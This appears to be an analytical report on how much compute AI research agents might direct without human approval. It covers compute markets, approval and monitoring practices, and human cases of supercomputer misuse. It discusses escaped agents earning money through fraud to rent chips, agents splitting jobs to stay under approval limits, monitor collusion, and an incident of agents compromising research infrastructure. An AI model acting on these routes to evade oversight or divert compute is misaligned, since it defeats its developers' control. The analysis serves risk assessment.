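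The $50 billion figure may be too low. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about $20 billion (80%) more than it had forecast. Some of the increase probably went to compute. OpenAI also raised the long-term compute target it gave investors from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

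### The leading developers' share of the world's compute

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed several years of figures for how much electrical power its computing equipment can draw. That capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into H100-equivalents based on the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably used. For the other companies, it combined disclosures about power with financial filings, outside estimates and its own analysis of large data centres.

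| Developer, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use chips for other purposes, such as recommending posts and serving cloud customers. The estimate for OpenAI depends on what the company meant by power capacity. Epoch AI assumed that the 1.9 gigawatts covered only the computing equipment. If the figure also included cooling and the rest of the building, OpenAI would have up to 30% fewer chips.

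Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six. OpenAI's share of the running total would be between 10% and 15%. The median estimates for all five developers add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million and 51% of the 12 million. Epoch AI concluded that the five probably had less than half of the running total.

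Frontier developers may have no more than half of the world's AI compute, but much of the rest isn't for rent. Meta, for example, uses some of it to run its recommender systems, and cloud customers have already reserved a lot of it under long contracts.

The developers' share of the world's compute is also likely to grow. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute each year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years, but the compute left for everyone else still grows to about 12 times its starting amount. An outsider could therefore have more compute available to rent each year and still fall further behind an AI inside one of the two companies.

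### How the rental market works

The largest sellers are the hyperscale clouds (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), which rent out all kinds of computing. GPU clouds, often called neoclouds, specialise in AI chips. CoreWeave is one of the best known.

A customer can rent chips by the hour or sign a contract for a year or more. The cheapest hourly option is often a spot market, where a cloud company sells spare capacity at a changing price and can take the chips back at short notice, so it suits work that can stop and restart. Long contracts usually cost less per hour than ordinary hourly rentals because the seller knows the chips will be in use.

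Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute from July to September 2026, and that it cost "significantly more" than similar compute under the company's multi-year contracts. Anthropic's signed commitments, almost all for compute and infrastructure, came to $895.4 billion. Some of these contracts last up to 20 years.

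Developers with more chips than they need can also rent them out. In May 2026, SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that by October the two companies had signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. SpaceX also rents compute to Google, and WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* says that SpaceX expects to sign more contracts of this kind.

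The price of a GPU-hour depends on how one measures it. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual neocloud rentals put an H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Newer Nvidia chips cost much more, at $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300 in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A B200 does a little over twice as much arithmetic as an H100, so a buyer who needs only arithmetic would get more per dollar from the H100.

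Supply was tight for much of 2026, and by May prices had risen by about 30%. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus. Prices for multi-year contracts on some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30% to 40% in a few weeks, according to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). The report attributes the fall partly to new American export controls, which left more chips on the domestic market, and partly to weaker demand from AI companies, which faced higher financing costs and data centre delays.

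The fall was uneven. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. But Elon Musk said prices for the large clusters used to train AI models were still rising. On one rental platform, the hourly price of a B200 fell by only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, and EconoTimes' measure rose in the last week of the month. An outsider could probably rent a small cluster more easily in December than in the spring, but not necessarily a large one.

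### How much a stranger could rent

These prices do not show how many chips a new customer could get at short notice. Anthropic's purchases give some idea of how many a well-known company can get. If its short-term compute cost twice the H100 price above, $5 billion would have paid for about 410,000 H100s for the whole quarter. Colossus 1 is similar in size. A buyer that sellers trust can therefore rent hundreds of thousands of chips within months.

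An unknown buyer would find it much harder to rent a large cluster, even if no law required the seller to check the buyer's identity. Building one costs billions of dollars, and lenders want to know who will pay the rent. Epoch AI found that investors were willing to lend against Anthropic's long-term commitments, at least when suppliers such as Broadcom and Google took on part of the risk. Dina reports that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes its borrowing expensive. If lenders are this careful with two of the best-known AI companies, an anonymous customer would probably have to pay in advance and answer many questions.

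Small rentals involve much less scrutiny. At $2.74 an hour per chip, a server with eight H100s costs about $22 an hour, and the seller has little to lose if the customer disappears. EconoTimes' sample of advertised prices alone covered 34 providers. To keep a determined AI agent from renting any GPUs, every provider would have to check every customer, even those renting a single server. The agent could still rent them if one provider was careless or one person was willing to rent on its behalf.

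A thousand separate servers are less useful than a single cluster with the same number of chips. Training a large model requires chips that can exchange data very quickly, which servers at different companies cannot do. Even running a frontier model could be difficult. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so a single copy of a model with five terabytes of weights would need at least eight connected servers. An outsider could use scattered servers for smaller models, or for tasks that divide into independent parts. A research agent may get chips that its developer has already connected for training.

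### What 1% of OpenAI's research compute would buy

Suppose OpenAI spends $50 billion on compute in 2026, devotes five sevenths of it to research, the same share as in 2024, and lets agents direct 1% of the research compute. The agents would direct about $357 million of compute. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would rent about 16,300 accelerators running continuously for the year.

At current prices, the number is somewhat lower. At $2.74 an hour, $357 million pays for about 14,900 H100s, or about 11,500 at the advertised price of $3.53. If research takes only half of OpenAI's compute, as in 2025, the 1% is worth $250 million and pays for 10,400 H100s at $2.74.

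The share of compute that agents direct is by far the least certain number, and 1% is only an illustration. The table shows the results for different shares, with every chip priced at $2.74 an hour.

| Share of research compute that agents direct | If research takes half of all compute | If research takes five sevenths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $25 million, 1,000 H100s | $36 million, 1,500 H100s |
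| 1% | $250 million, 10,400 H100s | $357 million, 14,900 H100s |
| 10% | $2.5 billion, 104,000 H100s | $3.6 billion, 149,000 H100s |
| 50% | $12.5 billion, 521,000 H100s | $17.9 billion, 744,000 H100s |

OpenAI probably gets more chips for its money than the table suggests, because it rents in bulk and on long contracts. Epoch AI expected the company's computing power to grow about fourfold in 2026. If that growth were steady, OpenAI would average 3.8 million H100-equivalents over the year, and its $50 billion would come to about $1.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. At that price, even the lower estimate of $250 million would pay for about 19,000 H100-equivalents running all year.

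Even 1% would be enough to do serious AI research. It would be worth more than the $216 million that Z.ai, which develops its own large models, spent on research compute in a year, though that figure excludes hardware Z.ai owned. Over a year, 14,900 H100s would supply about three quarters of the chip-hours in the GPT-4.5 example above. A group of agents with that much compute could do far more than small tests, provided it could use the chips together.

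The true share could be well above or below 1%. METR's speedrun ratios imply $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion of experiments a year for 1,000 OpenAI researchers, which would be roughly 5% to 29% of the company's research compute. But the true amount may be well below that range, and people may have chosen many of the experiments.

### What an AI outside a developer could afford

In a November 2024 analysis, METR examined rogue replication, in which AI agents outside anyone's control earn money, obtain hardware and run more copies of themselves. METR initially thought such agents might struggle to earn enough to expand. It came to think that even fairly weak agents could earn a lot in many areas, and it found no decisive barrier to stop them from multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

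METR's example was business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates someone such as a supplier or a senior manager to trick a company into sending money. METR estimated that AI agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5% of that market. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, $200 million would rent about 8,300 H100s for a year. 1% of OpenAI's spending on research compute would rent somewhat more.

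When METR wrote in 2024, 1% of OpenAI's research compute was worth about $50 million, so outside agents with $200 million from scams would have had four times as much to spend. Since then, OpenAI's research compute has grown five to seven times, and the price of an H100-hour has risen by about a third from the $2 that Epoch AI took as typical in 2024. Unless the amount agents could earn outside has grown about as fast, the advantage has shifted towards agents inside a developer.

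The amount of compute an escaped agent could rent may have grown, because agents are now much more capable and could also earn money legally. Anthropic earned just over $2 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini. If an escaped agent could sell its work on similar terms, it could keep renting more chips with the profit. But an anonymous seller would have to charge much less, because it would lack Anthropic's known brand and large corporate customers. It would also be competing with the developer it had escaped from, which would probably have better models by then.

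METR's estimate was for income, and the agents could not spend all of it on new compute. They would have to pay for the chips on which they ran the scams, and probably for help moving the money. The estimate also assumed a 5% market share, which would take time to win from experienced criminals, and the agents could rent only as many chips as they had already earned the money for. A research agent inside a developer has none of these expenses and can start using its budget at once.

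An outsider has more freedom in how it uses its compute, because a cloud company normally knows much less about what its customers are running than a developer can know about its own agents' experiments. A smaller amount of rented compute could therefore be more useful to a misaligned agent than a larger research budget, if the developer watched that budget closely.

In quantity alone, $200 million of compute equals 0.6% to 0.8% of OpenAI's research compute in 2026. If the scams brought in $500 million, the share would be 1.4% to 2%. Agents that directed 0.1% of research compute would therefore have less than METR's outsiders could afford. Agents that directed 10% would have more than 100,000 chips, which an anonymous buyer would struggle to rent even with enough money.

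## Whether humans will keep approving each experiment

An agent directs compute only if it can launch jobs without asking a person first. Premise 3 is the prediction that people will stop choosing each job, mainly because agents make requests much faster than anyone can read them. But a few very large jobs use most of the compute, so people could control most of it by reading only a small share of the requests.

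### More requests than people can read

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays (about 46 hours) per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Even spread over a full 24 hours, that is almost two agents running at any moment for the average researcher. More than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents. OpenAI's September count of simultaneous agents included subagents, which other agents start, so some of these agents may take instructions from another agent instead of a researcher.

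Fewer people outside the company's research teams work this way. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

A single agent running short experiments can submit them faster than a person can review them. SkyPilot's agent submitted about 910 jobs in eight hours, or one every 32 seconds. A person who took ten minutes to read each job's code and decide whether to run it could review 48 jobs in that time, so reviewing all 910 would have taken 19 people. At the $150 an hour that METR used for skilled researchers, the reviews would have cost almost $23,000, while the chips cost roughly $260.

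Requiring a person's approval also means an agent can start experiments only during working hours. Suppose an agent's experiments take two hours each, and it needs each result to design the next one. It could finish 12 a day if it didn't need approval. If a person who works from nine to five must approve each one, the agent can start experiments at nine, eleven, one, three and five, and then has to wait until morning. It finishes five a day, even if the person always answers immediately.

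### What waiting costs

Waiting for human approval looks expensive if it leaves chips idle. If 512 accelerators that cost $2.50 an hour each sit idle for three hours until somebody approves a job, the developer spends $3,840 on unused computing time. One such wait every day would cost about $1.4 million a year.

But a developer can usually avoid this loss. A job that needs approval before it enters the queue doesn't hold any chips, so the scheduler can give them to other jobs. The developer loses the full $3,840 only if it has reserved the chips for this agent, or if the job has already started and the agent pauses it to ask a question. In most cases, the main problem is that the result arrives three hours later, which delays any work that depends on it.

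An agent with several independent ideas can work on another one while it waits for approval, so delay matters much more when each experiment builds on the last. A single three-hour wait matters little, but 100 such waits in a row would delay a project by twelve and a half days. Developers would therefore gain the most from removing approvals that agents need repeatedly, and much less from removing one approval before a run that lasts for weeks.

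### Between full approval and none

One compromise is to require human approval only for large jobs. For example, a developer could set its scheduler to accept agents' jobs that use up to eight chips for up to two hours, and to send anything larger to a person for approval. But many small jobs can add up to a large one, and an agent could split up its work to stay under the limit.

A fixed quota caps the total an agent can spend on compute. METR used one in its speedrun test, where each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Such a delegated budget limits how much compute an agent can misuse, but the agent could still spend all of it on something other than its assigned research.

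The developer can also let jobs run and review them afterwards. In Prime Intellect's two-week project, for instance, people intervened about once per 100 runs. This approach works only if somebody notices a problem and can stop it in time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research inference and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system fails. OpenAI describes the system as covering inference, so a training job that an agent has already launched may need to be cancelled separately.

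Those 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to act, and noticing the problem can take much longer. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, describes how the METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways a misaligned Claude could misuse its access. Many experiments would finish in the few days, or at most weeks, that Rein estimated the company would need to catch such a model.

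Another AI system can review the work much sooner. In the project by Chen and colleagues, a Claude model had to approve the code before any training began. OpenAI instead checks its agents as they work. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more expensive AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists four automated layers of checks before a person responds. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

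OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much inference compute as the work it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. If the same ratio applied to the median researcher's agents in October, monitoring $2,400 of daily use would cost $480 a day. That would pay for just over three hours of a skilled person's time, far too little to read 46 hours of agents' work. AI review is therefore fairly expensive but much cheaper than human review. It is also narrower, because OpenAI's monitors look for misconduct and don't judge whether an experiment is worth the compute.

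Wiblin pointed out that AI companies use their own models as monitors, so a model may review a copy of itself. A company can test for collusion between the two by planting staged misconduct and checking whether the monitor reports it. He said companies weren't yet doing this at scale because they mostly didn't consider such collusion a problem.

Developers also still require human approval for some actions that use little compute but could do serious harm. According to 80,000 Hours, two people must approve access to model weights at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Rundown AI cites an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Agents already control some compute at Google DeepMind, but Kavukcuoglu did not say what approvals they need.

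### Approval by habit

Human approval is useful only if the person considers the request. Coding agents normally ask before they take certain actions, but users can switch these prompts off. Wiblin says most people who use agents in tech companies do this, in what he calls "dangerously-skip-permissions" mode. The agent can then do anything its user can do without asking, which at an AI developer usually includes starting cloud jobs. Wiblin cites no survey to support this, and he adds that AI companies may be more careful than others. But users have a clear incentive to switch the prompts off, since the prompts interrupt them and an agent that never asks gets more done.

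Leaving the prompts on doesn't guarantee careful review either. If one job in a thousand deserves refusal, someone who reviews 48 jobs a day would approve jobs for about a working month before seeing a bad one, and would probably be reading much less carefully by then. The agent may also know the experiment better than the reviewer and be able to write a convincing case for it. Agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval wrote at length about methods that hardly worked.

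A developer could therefore keep its approval rule long after people had stopped making real decisions. Its records would still show a person's name beside each job, so outsiders would struggle to tell when premise 3 had become true.

People may also lose track of experiments as informal contact declines. OpenAI reported that several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them, apparently because coding agents now solve many of these problems. This saves time, but it also means fewer people hear what their colleagues, or their colleagues' agents, are running.

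### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how restrictions on compute can disrupt research. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down its training container service, which runs programs in separate environments. It later restored the service with significant new restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, fell sharply while teams adapted their work. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

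The restrictions on 7 August were narrower and required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. Astra-class models lost a further 59.2% of their GPUs, and a 17.2% rise in allocation to other classes of model offset about 85% of this loss.

The percentages have different bases, but combining them shows how much compute went unused. Suppose Astra-class work had 100 GPUs before the restrictions. It lost about 59, and other work gained 85% of those, or about 50. Those 50 GPUs were a 17.2% increase, so other work must have started with about 293. The total therefore fell from about 393 GPUs to 384, a drop of only about 2%.

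This evidence covers one week and only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed. The period was also unusual, because most of the GPUs running Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August had been used to test safety and security improvements. OpenAI describes the pattern as "consistent with substitution", which doesn't prove that the restrictions caused the whole increase elsewhere. But OpenAI also says researchers reported finding other uses for the compute.

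The restrictions delayed research much more than they idled hardware. The GPUs were busy, but often with work OpenAI would not otherwise have chosen. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads remained paused.

The difference between the two months also suggests which approval rules would leave many chips idle. If a developer holds back one class of job, as OpenAI did in August, other jobs can use the chips. If it holds back nearly every job, as a rule requiring human approval for every experiment might, far fewer jobs are left to use them. A developer can therefore require approval for its largest or riskiest jobs while leaving fairly few chips idle. However, compute will tend to shift to jobs the rule doesn't cover. If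 jobs of 256 chips need approval, for instance, researchers and agents have a reason to design jobs for 255.

### Reasons to keep people involved

Large jobs are worth checking because a failed run can waste far more money than ten minutes of a researcher's time costs. A week-long job on 1,024 GPUs costs about $430,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. On Meta's larger research cluster, 24% of jobs ended because of a program error. Such a failure may come early and waste little, but a run can also finish successfully and turn out to have tested the wrong thing.

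Scarce compute also gives people a reason to stay involved, since every job an agent runs may displace somebody else's. But developers can settle most of these conflicts with quotas, without reviewing each job. People have more reason to choose the experiments themselves if they choose better than agents do. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI researchers criticised agents' research judgement in interviews for the company's November report. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage in ideas, so this reason for people to choose the experiments may not last long.

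Security incidents have had the clearest effect so far. After the July incident, OpenAI examined each workload before letting it resume, which is close to full approval. In early August, members of its technical staff said at a cybersecurity conference that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

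The more lasting response has been to limit what a job can reach. For Astra and similarly capable models, OpenAI introduced isolated testing environments, restricted network and tool access, and stronger protection for model weights. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described isolating models during research and monitoring them closely once staff begin to use them. These controls may make human approval seem less necessary, because a badly chosen experiment can do less harm in an isolated environment.

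Regulation could have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to enact safety and security rules and to require developers to secure the systems they control. A developer could probably comply through isolation and monitoring, without having a person approve every job. A law that did require human approval would be much easier to enforce for a few enormous runs than for thousands of small ones.

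The effect of liability is harder to predict. If an agent's job damaged another company's systems, the developer would want to show that a competent person had reviewed it. But thousands of logged approvals for jobs that nobody had time to read could look worse in court than an honest policy of reviewing only some jobs. If so, developers would have reason to review fewer jobs more carefully.

### Which jobs will keep a human decision

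On cost alone, a job is worth reviewing if the waste the review is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time. At $150 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $25. If one review in ten prevents a job that would have been entirely wasted, the review pays for itself when the job costs more than $250, or 100 GPU-hours at $2.50 each. The threshold would be higher if it accounted for delay and lower if it accounted for the danger of misuse. The table applies the same price to jobs of different sizes and gives the arrangement that seems most likely for each.

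| Job | Cost | Likely arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 chip for five minutes | $0.21 | Agent decides within a quota |
| 8 chips for two hours | $40 | Agent decides within a quota |
| 512 chips for three hours | $3,840 | Person approves now, probably an AI reviewer later |
| 1,024 chips for a week | $430,000 | Person approves |
| 60,000 chips for 120 days | $432 million | Senior staff decide, with a safety review |

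It is least certain whether humans will keep approving the jobs in the middle of the table. A human review of the 512-chip job would be well worth $25, but an AI reviewer could catch many of the same errors in minutes, at any hour. As agents' judgement improves and a developer runs more jobs of this size, it will probably have humans review only the ones the AI reviewer flags as unusual.

Humans seem most likely to keep approving the largest runs, because these are few and a mistake in one can waste months. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI is still working on a framework for this, and it treats full safety cases (detailed, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable) as an aspiration. But it is moving towards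 more scrutiny of these runs.

Premise 3 could therefore hold for nearly all jobs without holding for most compute. If jobs of 256 GPUs or more took about two thirds of a frontier developer's GPU time, as they did on Meta's larger cluster, people who approved every job of that size would still control most of the compute. At OpenAI, the remaining third would be roughly $8 billion to $12 billion of research compute in 2026. People choose many of the smaller jobs today, but if agents took over those jobs, the agents would direct far more than the 1% used as an illustration earlier.

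Agents would also influence decisions about the large jobs that still needed human approval. A researcher deciding whether to run a job on 1,024 chips usually relies on smaller experiments to judge whether the idea works. If agents have chosen those experiments, run them and written up the results, the researcher can refuse the job but may have little independent evidence for doing so.

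## Researchers who misused institutional supercomputers

Universities and government laboratories have long given researchers computing time on terms similar to those of a delegated compute budget. A researcher gets an account and an allocation, chooses the jobs, and is supposed to use the time for an approved project. Some people have used it for something else, usually to mine cryptocurrency, which means running large calculations for a digital currency's network in return for new coins. These cases are relevant to premise 4, that an AI system given compute on such terms can use it for other purposes, although they all involved humans.

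### Bitcoin at two American centres

The best-documented case concerns an authorised user of two supercomputing centres funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). *Closeout Memorandum* (2021), from the NSF's Office of Inspector General, describes how one centre noticed odd behaviour in the user's account one weekend, including an open connection to a site abroad. The centre cut the connection and contacted him in case someone had broken into the account. He replied that he had started the computing himself as part of his research, but the centre later established that he had been mining bitcoin.

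It alerted the other NSF centres, and one of them found he had been mining there too. Both centres stopped his jobs and froze his accounts and those of his whole research group. His home institution then examined his activity on its own computers and found that he had been mining Litecoin, another digital currency. The inspector general did not publish how long any of this lasted.

The user generated about 78 bitcoins, using compute that cost an estimated $152,000 or more. NSF OIG's *OIG Semiannual Report March 2014* (2014) gives the cost as over $150,000 and the value of the coins as $8,000 to $10,000. He therefore got 5 to 7 cents' worth of bitcoin for each dollar of compute.

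NSF suspended him from government funding, but he avoided prosecution. Investigators lacked enough evidence of criminal intent, according to NSF OIG's *OIG Semiannual Report September 2014* (2014), and of unauthorised access, according to the closing memorandum. His legitimate account seems to have both let him run the jobs and made it harder to treat them as a crime. NSF proposed to bar him from funding for five years, but in March 2016 NSF OIG reported that the two sides had settled on an 18-month bar and 100 hours of community service.

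### Dogecoin at Harvard

A similar case came to light at Harvard in February 2014. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation* reported that a member of the university had set up a Dogecoin mining operation on Odyssey, a research cluster. insideHPC's *Harvard Supercomputer Highjacked to Mine Cryptocurrency* (2014) describes the cluster as having 14,000 processor cores. James Cuff, the assistant dean for research computing, told users in an email that the operation had been "consuming significant resources in order to participate in a mining contest". Harvard permanently banned the person from all its research computing facilities.

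Cuff and his colleagues declined to discuss the incident, so it is not publicly known how they noticed the mining or how long it lasted. They also did not publish the value of the coins or the compute. A Harvard researcher who invested in Dogecoin told the Crimson that many days of mining on Odyssey that week could have earned hundreds, perhaps thousands, of dollars, but this outsider's guess is too imprecise to support a ratio.

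### Unused computers at Sarov

In February 2018, the nuclear centre in Sarov, where the Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb, announced that somebody had tried to use its equipment to mine cryptocurrency. The Moscow Times' *Russia Busts Crypto Miners at Secret Nuclear Weapons Lab* reported that month that the centre keeps its supercomputers, which are some of the most powerful in Russia, on a network isolated from the internet.

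Courts later convicted three employees. According to court materials described in The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019), their activities took place between May and September 2017 and caused $17,700 in damage. The employees worked mostly at night, on unused computers. The Moscow Times refers to a supercomputer, while Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* (2019) refers to unused work computers on the institute's local network.

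The engineers' attempt to go online appears to have exposed them. Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018) reported that the centre caught them after they connected the supercomputer to the internet, then handed them over to the Federal Security Service.

The punishments were much harsher than in the American case. One employee got three years and three months in a penal colony, and another got a suspended sentence of four years. A third paid a fine of 450,000 roubles, about $7,000, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab* (2019). The man sent to the penal colony was also convicted of illegally accessing computer information and spreading a virus, so he had gone beyond the access his job gave him. None of the reports gives the three men's earnings, if any.

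### A contractor at CSIRO

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, hired a contractor in January 2018 to archive data and support software. The job gave him access to its servers and supercomputers. He soon began using them to mine the digital currencies Ethereum and Monero. CSIRO noticed a serious loss of performance and reported it to the police, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020).

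iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer* gives precise figures from the sentencing hearing. Over just more than a month, the contractor ran 2,903 command scripts and mined coins worth A$9,422. CSIRO valued the lost capacity at A$76,668, so he made about 12 cents for each dollar of compute. The magistrate found no permanent damage to CSIRO's operations but said the mining had slowed the machines, which the Royal Australian Navy and a heart research institute also used.

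Police searched the man's home in March 2018. He admitted guilt almost at once, but the court did not sentence him until September 2020. He received 15 months, to be served in the community, with 300 hours of community service.

### Sabotage at ByteDance

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with AI model training in a research project. It accused him of tampering with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. The company rejected online claims that the sabotage had affected 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars, but it sued him for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

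The intern was accused of interference, not of taking compute for himself, so there are no proceeds to compare with the compute's value. But ByteDance sought damages of about seven times the cost of the compute in the American bitcoin case. Someone with ordinary access to a training cluster may therefore be able to do more harm by disrupting other people's jobs than by running their own.

### The ratio of proceeds to compute

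Only two of the mining cases have published figures for both proceeds and compute.

| Case | How long it lasted | Proceeds | Value of compute or damage | Proceeds per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two NSF-funded centres | Not published | $8,000 to $10,000 | over $150,000 | 5 to 7 cents |
| Harvard | Not published | Not published | Not published | Unknown |
| Sarov | May to September 2017 | Not published | $17,700 | Unknown |
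| CSIRO | Just over a month | A$9,422 | A$76,668 | 12 cents |

Mining bitcoin on a supercomputer pays so little because the miner competes with people who have much better equipment. Miners earn coins roughly in proportion to their share of all mining calculations. As more computing power joins, the network makes mining harder, so each calculation earns less. *US Government Bans Professor for Mining Bitcoin with A Supercomputer* (Alexander and Cohen, 2014) points out that only purpose-built chips mine efficiently. The owners of those chips keep adding more as long as they make a profit, which pushes the reward for each calculation down towards their costs.

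Suppose it costs $90 to mine $100 of bitcoin on purpose-built chips, and a general research machine costs 20 times as much for the same calculations. Mining the same $100 on the research machine would take $1,800 of compute, a return of less than 6 cents per dollar spent.

A supercomputer's price also covers features that don't help a miner. A physicist who had used Odyssey told the Crimson that its individual processors were not much more powerful than a laptop, and that its strength came from connecting many of them so they could exchange data quickly. A climate model needs those connections, but mining doesn't because each processor can work on its own guesses.

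The CSIRO contractor may have done better because Ethereum and Monero were designed to suit ordinary graphics chips and processors. With only two cases, though, the difference between 6 and 12 cents could easily come from how each institution valued its compute. CSIRO's figure covers the reduced capacity to run other people's jobs, including hardware and software, whereas the inspector general did not publish a breakdown.

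The American ratio also changed later, when the government took the bitcoins and auctioned them. NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018) put the proceeds at almost $820,000, which is about $10,500 a coin and more than five times the cost of the compute. The gain came from holding bitcoin while its price rose roughly a hundredfold, not from mining it cheaply. At the prices behind the original valuation, the $152,000 of compute would have bought between 1,200 and 1,500 bitcoins, and the researcher had mined 78.

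### Why diverting free compute still pays

A return of 6 cents on the dollar would be a heavy loss for anyone who paid for the compute, but none of these people did. The NSF-funded researcher got coins worth at least $8,000 and paid nothing for the machines. A student who had mined bitcoin told the Crimson that a miner with ordinary equipment would take "quite some time" to make a profit, but that somebody using a university's cluster would have few costs, if any.

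The main downside for the person is the risk of punishment. Suppose the CSIRO contractor had valued avoiding a conviction, community service and damage to his career at A$100,000, and expected to lose the coins if caught. Mining A$9,422 in coins would have been worth the risk only if he put his chance of being caught below about 9%. If he had valued avoiding the punishment at A$10,000, it would have been worth the risk at a chance of up to 48%.

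A person who cares only about the proceeds will waste $150,000 of somebody else's compute to get $8,000. A poor rate of return therefore limits how much a misuser can gain, but not how much compute they are willing to take. If anything, somebody who needs a fixed sum will take more compute when the rate is worse.

The loss can be much smaller when the machines would otherwise be idle, which may be one reason the Sarov court's figure was only $17,700 for several months of mining. An agent that diverted idle chips, such as those Prime Intellect lent its agents, would also displace little other work, so fewer people would have reason to complain.

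### What carries over to AI agents

The comparison is closest on access. The NSF-funded researcher and the CSIRO contractor had accounts because their work required them, and the machines ran their jobs like anyone else's. A research agent that tried to use compute for its own ends would also have been given access for its work, and its jobs would run like any others.

The comparison also works fairly well for checks on what compute is used for. Where the method of detection is known, the institutions noticed side effects: a strange connection, slow machines, or an attempt to go online from an isolated network. Nobody appears to have caught a miner by reviewing a job's purpose before it ran. When the American centre did ask about purpose, the user had an innocent explanation ready.

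Rules about purpose can be hard to enforce because the same program may be allowed for one user and forbidden for another. The University of Michigan's *Do not use U-M resources for cryptocurrency mining* (2018), for example, bans mining on university computers except for coursework and research approved by its faculty. A reviewer who recognised a mining program would still have to find out whether somebody had approved it. Reviewers would likewise have to check whether an AI experiment with deceptive models had been approved.

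An agent might also produce fewer side effects than a miner. Mined coins are useful only outside the institution, so a miner normally needs an external connection. An agent that secretly trained a model inside the developer's cluster would not need one, and it would not have to slow anyone else's jobs if it stayed within its quota. However, a developer can monitor an agent's written reasoning, while a university has no comparable access to a researcher's thinking.

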